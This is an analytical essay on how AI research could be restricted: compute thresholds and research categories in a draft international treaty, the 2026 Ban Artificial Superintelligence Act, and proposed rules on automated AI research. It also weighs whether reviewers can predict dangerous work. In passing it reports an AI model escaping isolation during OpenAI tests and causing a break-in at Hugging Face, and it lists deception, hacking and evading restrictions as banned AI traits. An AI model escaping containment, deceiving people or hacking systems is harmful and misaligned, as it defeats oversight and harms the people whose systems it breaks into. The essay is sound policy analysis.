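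MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, so the drafters cautiously chose a number below the frontier. They acknowledge that this is still a "gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train one with the methods known when the treaty begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with better methods discovered illegally.

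The drafters chose these numbers in 2025 and expected a treaty to take effect one or two years later. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP after one year would achieve as much as a run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP using 2025 methods. That is about how much compute it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which the drafters placed near the state of the art in August 2025. The safety margin below that level is probably already gone.

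#### How much weight compute can bear

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that two people who distrust each other can estimate a training run's compute before the run begins and get roughly the same answer. No official has to judge the merits of an idea, and developers are unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, calls such thresholds one of the best available ways to pick out models for further scrutiny.

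However, choosing which models to scrutinize is a more modest task than choosing which to ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk and that training compute is an even less direct one. On this view, compute should serve as an initial filter but should not directly determine high-stakes decisions. Experts who took part in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, but were divided on the role of training compute.

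MIRI replies that a better measure is of little use if it becomes available only after someone has built the dangerous system. That is a good reason to use compute for a ceiling on training, but it does not help decide which research to forbid. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that around half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had taken less than about 10^21 FLOP to develop. That is a tenth of the level at which the treaty's monitoring starts. A researcher could discover a way to train AI with much less compute without coming near either the monitoring threshold or the training ceiling.

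### The subject of the research

A subject line forbids work on particular topics. Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts four:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed
- methods of training across scattered sites that would let people develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
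- advances in manufacturing AI-relevant chips or their components
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips.

Under its opening clause, the article applies only to research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, remains permitted if it does not advance general capabilities towards superintelligence.

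The technical body's Research Controls division then classifies restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research. They must prevent prohibited research and not assist it, including by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. But the draft does not assign any of the four topics to either class, so a researcher could learn from the treaty that a project is restricted but not whether it is prohibited.

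#### Would the wording work?

If a doctoral student found a way to cut the compute needed for training by 10%, few people would call that dramatic. But if ten students each found such a saving and the savings multiplied, they would cut the compute by 65%, which is nearly a threefold gain, or about a year's progress by the drafters' estimate. A narrow reading of "dramatically" would therefore allow the gradual progress the drafters want to stop, while a broad one would restrict most work on training methods.

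The drafters' commentary adopts the broad reading, under which the prohibition covers any work that could make training more efficient, even if the effect is not dramatic. The commentary also includes improvements to inference, although the first category in Article VIII mentions only training. A researcher who relied on the article's wording could therefore do work that its drafters meant to prohibit.

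The exemption for specific applications applies only if the work does not advance general capabilities towards superintelligence, so researchers would have to answer the same difficult question to use it. The treaty's examples of specific applications include scientific discovery, which could include discoveries about AI. Researchers' intentions would not settle the question. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tested it mainly on translation. A reviewer could reasonably have classed that as a specific application, yet the drafters cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold.

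The categories on chips are easier to understand because they contain no vague words like "significantly", but they could do more harm to other industries. The drafters acknowledge that some processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips. The opening clause might protect a company that improves such a process for phones, but the company would have to persuade Research Controls that the improvement would not also help AI.

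#### Who may move the line?

The drafters expect the categories to need frequent revision, and they let the technical body redraw them. The body's head, the Director-General, can change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the approval of the Executive Council, where each member has a veto. The council's initial members are the United States and China. Other countries would each have a representative in Research Controls but no veto, so a research project in Britain or Brazil could immediately become illegal without that country's consent.

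There is a good case for this flexibility. If someone published a method that made training ten times cheaper, a treaty that took years to amend would be too slow to stop others from building on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), another proposal for a pause, also argues that regulators should be able to revise compute thresholds quickly. The EU already lets the Commission update its threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

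Changing a number is less disruptive than changing a list of forbidden topics, though. The European Commission consulted on a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. It then raised the threshold tenfold, to 10^23, about two weeks before the rules took effect. That was short notice, but the change followed a public consultation, and developers above the threshold faced extra duties rather than a prohibition.

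Legal certainty matters more under the treaty because the treaty requires governments to punish violations. People should be able to find out what is illegal before they do it. Research Controls must answer researchers' questions about the boundaries, which would help, but the draft sets no deadline for answers and does not protect researchers who rely on an answer that later changes. Negotiators could fix this by making answers binding and giving researchers time to stop safely when a boundary changes. They could also keep the emergency power, provided that nobody could be punished for work done before a change.

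#### Is a subject line worth its costs?

Supporters of drawing the line by subject argue that it would block research into methods that could produce more capable AI within a compute cap. Scher and colleagues worry about steady improvements in training, but also about sudden jumps such as the transformer, which might come with little warning, and about entirely different approaches to AI that could need far less compute.

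Critics may still object that the rule would restrict much harmless work while missing people who work in secret with a few chips. The drafters concede part of this objection, since they call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect the restrictions to be somewhat broad within AI. Halting chip production may be an alternative. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers the possibility that the hardware needed for dangerous AI does not exist yet. In that case, a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades without any limits on algorithmic research. But factories have kept producing AI chips since then, so this option becomes less promising every year.

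The whitelist in Article IV is a partial solution because it names the methods that developers may use in monitored runs, so nobody has to describe every dangerous method in advance. A developer can check a plan against the list, and an inspector can compare the list with the code. However, developers could not use a harmless new method in a run above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body had approved it. The list also does not apply to small experiments, where much of the research happens.

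### Purpose

A law could instead forbid people to work on AI with the aim of creating superintelligence. Chemical weapons law depends partly on intended use, because many chemicals used in weapons also have peaceful uses. Researchers generally know what they are trying to do, and such a rule would not restrict doctors or climate scientists who use AI.

A test based on a project's purpose would be hard to verify, because an inspector can see code and documents but not intentions, and safety research often overlaps with capabilities research. A company could describe almost any project as an attempt to make AI safer or to cure a disease, and might believe it. A purpose test would also miss accidents. OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in had a harmless purpose, but the harm still occurred. The compute limits are meant to prevent people from creating superintelligence unintentionally,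 so they apply regardless of the developer's reasons.

Purpose would be more useful in setting penalties, which the draft treaty requires to be proportionate to the severity of the violation. A court could reasonably punish a hidden attempt to build superintelligence more harshly than an honest mistake about the meaning of "materially".

### Working conditions

The last kind of line concerns how people do research. A law could require laboratories to isolate dangerous experiments, register their plans in advance, keep records, and have their code reviewed. Scher discusses several such measures, including secure workplaces that ban researchers' own devices. Checking whether a laboratory has registered an experiment or isolated a network is fairly easy. The treaty takes this approach with its category of controlled research, which is legal as long as it is monitored.

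Such rules must also specify who has to follow them. Scher would apply them to organisations and researchers that are relatively likely to do prohibited work, such as today's AI companies. Applying them to every university department would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

Good conditions can make an experiment less dangerous without making its results safer. Researchers in a perfectly isolated laboratory could still discover a cheap way to train a dangerous model. The rules would also need regular updating, because precautions that contain one generation of models may fail with the next. OpenAI's isolation failed in the tests that led to the break-in.

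Requiring researchers to register projects could make a vague line based on subject matter more workable. A researcher unsure what "significantly increase" meant could submit a plan and get a decision about that project. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations, but would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, since an unregistered project would itself be a clear breach. Reviewers would still have to predict what a project might lead to, which Scher considers inherently difficult.

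## What would the American bills of 2026 forbid?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. It sets limits by outcome, capability and compute. The bill is unlikely to become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Its definitions still matter because Casar wants to follow it with a narrower bill and has cited this one to explain how the narrower bill would work.

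### Three categories of system

| Category | Test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| System with a precursor trait | Displays any one of six listed traits | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Advanced AI | Took 10^25 FLOP or more to train | Pause, then federal charters |

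The wording about destroying humanity closely resembles the draft treaty's definition of superintelligence and is just as hard to test. The precursor traits extend the ban to abilities that testers can look for before a superintelligence exists. According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Its list includes the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and an AI modifying its own functions.

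Some of these traits are very broad. Most capable chatbots can deceive a person if someone asks them to bluff in a game, and an agent that rewrites its own tools arguably modifies its own functions. Because the bill forbids possession, it could also apply to those who never built a model, such as a hospital that downloaded one and runs it on its own computers. On the other hand, the bill counts use inside a company as deployment, so it would cover internal research models like the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

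The threshold for advanced AI is ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. By the usual formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on about 24 trillion tokens would reach it. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would be illegal under the treaty but fall below the threshold for the American pause.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Its length is hard to predict because a president who disliked the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and issuing lenient rules, while Congress could prolong it for years by withholding the department's money. After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter, and would have to submit its plans before development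 and get approval before releasing a system to the public. A charter might not protect a company whose model displayed a precursor trait, because the ban on such models is separate from the pause.

The bill would directly restrain only the United States, though the new department would have to work with the State Department on international agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded to the bill's launch by calling for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

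### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that counted a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The ban in the bill they introduced three weeks later is narrower because it covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks.

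| System | Superintelligence in the summary? | Superintelligence in the bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people at most tasks but does not surpass them | Yes | No |
| Surpasses people at many kinds of task, but fewer than half | Probably | No |
| Surpasses people at most tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Poor at most tasks, but able to disempower humanity | Yes | Yes |

The top row describes what people usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly equals human reasoning. On the day the summary came out, OpenAI released its Astra model, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the summary's wording would have banned a product that had just gone on sale. Under the bill's wording, Astra could equal people at everything and still not count as superintelligence.

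The second row may matter more in practice. Frontier models already beat most people at a wide range of written tasks while failing at others that people find easy. A prosecutor could have argued that this was "a broad range". Showing that a model is better in most domains is harder, partly because there is no agreed list of domains to count. The summary also did not specify whether models were to be compared with an average person or with the best expert in each field, and that choice could easily decide the result for today's models.

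The sponsors changed the definition of superintelligence to exclude most or all present models, but the precursor traits may bring those models back under the ban.

### Would the Act outlaw models already in use?

Del Schlangen made this objection in Reason in November 2026. The bill's first precursor trait is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. By the sponsors' account, frontier laboratories already have systems with two of the forbidden traits. Schlangen concedes that people could argue over what "greatly" means, but points out that the word doesn't modify "automate".

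A defender of the bill could reasonably reply that "automate the process" could mean automating all of it, from choosing a question to training the improved model. If automating some steps were enough, such as writing code for a human researcher, the words about greatly accelerating research would add very little. A court might well prefer a reading in which each half of the phrase adds meaning. But a company's lawyers couldn't rely on that, particularly when the bill's sponsors use "automate" to describe what present models do.

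The narrower reading depends on what counts as "greatly", and there is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

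The doubling comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

These figures describe the whole change of pace, while the bill asks what AI contributes. If the earlier pace is 1, the present pace is p, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without that extra help the pace would be p − 0.8(p − 1). Dividing p by this gives the speed-up from AI:

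| Present pace (earlier pace = 1) | Pace without the added AI help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.1 |

METR offered the 80% as a guess alongside its main estimate, so applying it to the other rows is only illustrative. The comparison also understates AI's total contribution, because researchers were already using AI coding assistants in the earlier period. Still, a speed-up of 1.6 might or might not count as "great", and one of 1.1 clearly wouldn't. Whether possession is a crime under the bill would therefore depend on how a statistician handles the benchmarks.

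Another mismatch is that the bill refers to the capacity of a system, whereas METR studied a company with thousands of chips and many expert staff. The same model would speed up research much less at a small firm that could not afford to run the experiments the model proposed.

A second METR report from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more awkward for the bill. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold the company set itself for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. If both judgements are right, a system can come close to the first precursor trait without yet being very dangerous. An early warning should come before serious danger, so there is good reason for the trait to trigger closer monitoring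 before it carries a prison sentence.

The sponsors might accept that their bill would outlaw some existing systems. In a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar described today's models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and said that Congress should immediately ban such systems. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill on similar grounds. But Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. Those aims are hard to reconcile with a list of traits that applies to systems of any size, because a general-purpose model that helps design drugs can usually help write training code too.

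The September summary suggests a possible solution, in which the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and reserve destruction for superintelligence. That could work for some abilities, such as help with weapons, but it would work badly for AI research, because the skill that makes a model useful there is largely ordinary programming.

Schlangen also complains that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because laws on explosives work the same way and it is hard to see how else a law could deal with irreversible harm. It is persuasive only where the link between ability and harm is as loose as "could lead to".

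### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Casar has more recently suggested a law aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November, a day after METR published its assessment. In an interview released on 11 November, which Reason cites, he described a "skinny bill" that might win some Republican votes. His wording was milder there than in the post. He said Congress should act "until we have better control on the situation" and could not let self-improvement "go unabated". A law along those lines might be temporary, and might slow self-improvement without forbidding it.

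There is a good case for targeting automated research, because it could defeat a limit on compute more quickly than any other development. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a group including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration continuing over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the same findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though it calls that a naive extrapolation. A narrow ban would also leave most uses of present models alone.

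The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. Every frontier laboratory already does this in a weak sense, since staff use each model to help build the next. A law would have to specify how much is too much, and it could base that limit on any of several measures.

#### Speed

A law could forbid AI from speeding up research beyond some multiple. This would most directly measure what people fear, but METR's experience suggests it would be hard to enforce. If the limit were twice the earlier pace, a court could not tell whether Anthropic had broken the law, because METR's confidence interval for the speedup, 1.5 to 2.8, includes that limit. The estimate also relied on about a year of data, so a company might break the law for months before anyone could tell. And the public cannot check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent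 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster.

#### Share of the work

The share of research that AI does can be badly misleading, though it looks easier to measure. If research tasks are done one after another, and AI completes its share instantly while people take as long as before over the rest, research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

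Real research is more complicated, because experiments take time to run on chips however quickly somebody designs them. Even so, most of the acceleration probably still comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, and an inspector would struggle to tell 90% automation from 99%. A laboratory could also report that AI wrote nearly all its code while people still chose every experiment, which would be much less worrying than the figure alone makes it seem.

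#### Ability

A third possibility is to test whether models can do AI research and restrict the ones that can. Testing a model takes less time than measuring a company's progress over a year. However, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from METR, which makes such tests, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The tests may therefore be getting less reliable, which would be a problem for a law that relied on them alone.

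#### Human control

Lawmakers could instead regulate conduct. They might require a named person to approve each training run that an AI system proposes, forbid AI agents to start such runs themselves, and make laboratories keep logs of which model did what for inspectors to check. People may approve proposals without understanding them, especially as the proposals become more numerous and difficult, but regulating conduct is probably still the most workable basis for a narrow ban. Measurements of speed would be more useful for deciding when to investigate, where an error of 50% does less damage than in a criminal trial.

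### Regulating the pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a similar law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause. His plan would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators on site, and it would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

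The waiting period is a clever answer to the problem of measurement, because an inspector would check dates instead of estimating speed. It also restrains self-improvement more as the pace increases. If a laboratory produces a much stronger model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days means that the older model does the work for the first third to half of each cycle. If the cycle shortened to three months, the wait would take up most or all of it. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait about six, however capable the models became.

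That is still a lot of rounds. The rule also depends on what "much stronger" means, since a company might make many improvements that are each too small to trigger a wait. Comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor, would largely fix this.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is natural when a market leader proposes the rules, since large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a challenger can, and a mandatory wait could protect whoever is ahead. But the plan applies to frontier laboratories, so a start-up would face few of these costs until it had nearly caught up, and the wait would bind Anthropic too. Sacks's charge is a stronger reason to watch who writes the details than to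 expect the rules to fail. Anthropic's redactions support that concern, because having evaluators on the premises will reassure the public much less if companies can decide what the evaluators publish.

### Three cases

The table shows how each approach would probably treat three kinds of work. Casar's bill has no text yet, so the middle column assumes a self-improvement ban based on human control.

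| Case | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on self-improvement | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent used inside a laboratory | Illegal on a broad reading | Legal if people approve the important steps | Legal after a wait |
| University paper on cheaper training | Legal | Legal if people did the research | Legal |
| Test of dangerous abilities | Illegal without an exemption | Depends on the test | Required |

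Whether the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid a laboratory from using the coding agent depends on the meaning of a few words. A laboratory that uses the agent to write training code is deploying it internally. If "automate" covers single steps of research, the laboratory would be breaking the law, and so would anyone who funds the agent's development. If the word covers only the whole process, the laboratory would have to show that the agent does not "greatly" accelerate research. Under Amodei's plan, the laboratory would mainly have to show when it began using the agent.

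All three would allow the university paper, which is the largest difference between the American proposals and the draft treaty. The Sanders-Casar bill forbids only systems, so a researcher who cut the compute needed for training tenfold in small experiments could publish the method, although Article VIII of the treaty would restrict the same work. This spares universities a great deal of trouble, but it leaves the bill's compute threshold as vulnerable to algorithmic progress as the treaty's cap. The precursor traits might still cover a more capable model trained below the threshold, but only after somebody had trained it. A self-improvement ban could apply to the university only if an AI agent had found the method with little human involvement.

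The Sanders-Casar bill would discourage testing unless it included an exemption. A laboratory that tested a model for hacking ability and found it would have produced evidence that it possesses an illegal system, so its safest legal course would be to test as little as possible. The sponsors can't want this, because their summary calls for the new agency to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lives. An exemption for registered tests would solve the problem if it came with rules on isolation. A ban on self-improvement would need a similar exemption, since the most direct way to learn whether a model can improve an AI system is to let it try on a small one.

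Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes might have halted OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in, but only if they had the authority.

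## Can reviewers tell in advance which research is dangerous?

A ban on research needs reviewers who can read a plan and judge what the work might lead to. Reviewers could probably predict ordinary experimental results better than chance, especially with help from AI models. But nobody has shown that they could predict which results will be dangerous. Approving everything researchers call safety research would not solve the problem, because safety research often makes AI more capable too.

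### Why safety and capabilities research overlap

The best-known example of this overlap is learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them from safety teams, wanted to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked better. They trained a program to predict people's choices, then trained the robot to get high scores from that program. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

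In 2022 OpenAI used the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in the same way, later that year, and other companies' chatbots followed. A reviewer in 2017 would have seen a safety project tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

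The overlap is hard to avoid because people who compare answers reward skill as well as good behaviour. A model that reliably does what its user wants is also a better product.

Work on understanding models can have the same effect. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. They hoped this kind of understanding would help make models safe. Other researchers turned the behaviour into a quick test for new model designs. They used such tests to develop several designs, including Hyena, which matched the standard transformer with about 20% less training compute. The gain in capabilities was modest, since Hyena did not replace the transformer, but it came from work meant to serve safety.

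### Safetywashing

Reviewers might try to use measurements to tell safety research from capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested whether AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measured anything distinct from general capability. The paper defined safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

The researchers first tested dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to reduce each model's results to one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation among chat models. Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are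 identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
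| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just agree with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. How closely a benchmark tracked capability could also depend on the formula used to score it. Two common measures of calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations of 95.5% and 20.1% with accuracy on the same test.

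Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which safety topics are distinct from capability. They set out plausible arguments for and against each topic, but the arguments did not predict the topics' correlations with capability. This is discouraging for a review board, which would have little except such arguments to use in judging a research plan.

However, their measurements show whether more capable models score higher on a benchmark, while a reviewer needs to know whether a particular project would make models more capable. A project on resisting jailbreaks could produce a better training method, despite the negative correlation in the table. The study also left out work on understanding models because that field had no well-established benchmarks.

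Later studies give more reasons for caution in relying on benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. One score from a widely used bias test correlated more strongly with models' reasoning ability than with other tests of bias. Companies often report that score as their only measure of bias.

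*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of the 21 models tested. The link between models' scores and their capability again depended on the scoring method, and was strong for the benchmark's main score but weak for a score that counted only how often models recognised harmless records. A regulator therefore could not safely exempt a project just because its researchers promised to raise a safety score.

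### How well people and AI models predict results

Several research groups have tested whether anyone can predict the results of AI experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had worked better. They recruited 25 experts and had five judge each of 45 difficult pairs. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper-search tool was right for 29 (64.4%).

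The experts may be better than their score suggests, because they spent only about nine minutes on each judgement and the margin of error with 45 pairs is about 15 percentage points. The trained system reached 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, while off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. The trained system also got 21 of 33 comparisons of unpublished ideas right, which is encouraging but could be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) later reported 77.1% on a similar task for a small model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

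Newer models can make useful predictions of experiment results without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose and carry out 288 changes to machine-learning programs, about half of them meant to make the results worse. Five frontier models then predicted each new score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results.

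All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved a score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would underestimate large changes, because it would move uncertain predictions towards the average. If it could explain 49% of the variation, as Opus 5.5 did, it would predict an improvement of only about 1 standard deviation (0.49 × 2). Sensible reviewers will therefore tend to underestimate the largest advances, which matter most for a ban.

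AI models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) asked models of different ages to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The baseline was a naive guess that the next score will equal the last one, and random variation limits how accurate any prediction can be. Models have closed half the gap between that baseline and that limit, and if the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

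Records of earlier experiments help too. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by a team from Amazon and several universities, drew on more than 2,600 such records and found that knowledge from past experiments made models clearly better at ranking new ones. A review body would accumulate a similar collection and would have to guard it closely, because it would also be valuable for building better AI.

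Better forecasts do not always lead to better choices. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose 415 small experiments, forecast their success and rank them. The forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate, but Kanke could not show that a model's top-ranked experiment was better than the first one it proposed.

People may still be better than models at knowing when they are likely to be wrong. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test using experiments in the natural sciences, models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%. The experts' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, but the models' was not. A reviewer who knows a judgement is uncertain can ask for a second opinion or a smaller trial.

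### Why danger is harder to predict

Each of these studies concerned a result that somebody could measure soon after the experiment. A new training method could cause a catastrophe only if it worked, kept working at larger scale, reached someone willing to use it, and contributed to a system that escaped control. Scher notes that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly, so even the second step is uncertain. The later steps depend on what other people do, perhaps years afterwards.

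Reviewers also have no past cases of AI research causing human extinction to learn from, whereas Wen and colleagues could train their system on 6,000 comparisons with known answers. The existing studies also contain few radical ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 solutions proposed by AI models and found none with a genuinely new component, and the human experts' solutions had none either. Success at predicting the results of small adjustments may therefore be weak evidence that reviewers could predict the effects of an advance as large as the transformer.

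The task is even harder because dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 projects are dangerous, and that reviewers judge 82% of both dangerous and harmless projects correctly. That figure is generous, because it is the best model's accuracy on a much easier question. The reviewers would catch about 8 dangerous projects and miss 2. They would also flag about 1,800 harmless ones, or more than 200 for every dangerous project they caught. That many false alarms might be acceptable if flagged projects only got a closer look, but would be much harder to justify if they were forbidden.

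### How a review could work

The draft treaty contains parts of a review system, and Scher suggests others. With some additions, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Researchers register a plan before they start. They describe the methods, the compute and models they need, who will see the results, and how large an improvement they expect.
2. Reviewers classify the work as free, controlled or prohibited by a fixed deadline. Software could clear routine plans quickly and leave the doubtful ones to people.
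3. Researchers who disagree can appeal to a panel that took no part in the first decision.
4. Controlled work goes ahead under agreed conditions, such as isolation from the internet, and reviewers check the results before publication.
5. If a result exceeds the expected improvement by a set margin, the researchers pause and the reviewers classify the project again.
6. Anyone who makes a dangerous discovery by accident, including in free research, reports it through a secure channel.

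Biology's review boards already do something similar for certain experiments. The appeal would be an important addition, because the treaty does not provide one for decisions on particular projects. Reviewers would have to give the researcher reasons, but those reasons could be dangerous. A reviewer who explained that a method might make training ten times cheaper would be telling the researcher that it was worth trying.

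The fifth step matters most, because reviewers are likely to underestimate large advances. Suppose a team expects to cut training compute by 5% and the agreed limit is 20%. If the saving turns out to be 40%, the team must stop before refining the method or sharing it. A team could avoid having to stop by registering an expected saving of 50%, but it would then face a stricter review at the start.

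The margin also has to be larger than the random variation between runs. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the strongest human researchers measured this variation first and ignored any improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. An automated laboratory that rarely repeated its experiments would produce many false alarms.

The draft treaty requires each government to set up secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries. The government then shares the reports with the Research Controls division, where every member country has a representative. A full report of a cheap training method could therefore spread the method to dozens of governments. It would be safer to report what the discovery makes possible and let only a few people see the method. Researchers who report promptly would also need protection from punishment, or many would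 keep quiet.

AI models could help with the reviewing, as they could with checking code, but a good automated reviewer would be dual-use. If a regulator built a program that could spot the most powerful new training methods, a laboratory could use it to choose what to work on. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system to train AI models to generate better research ideas.

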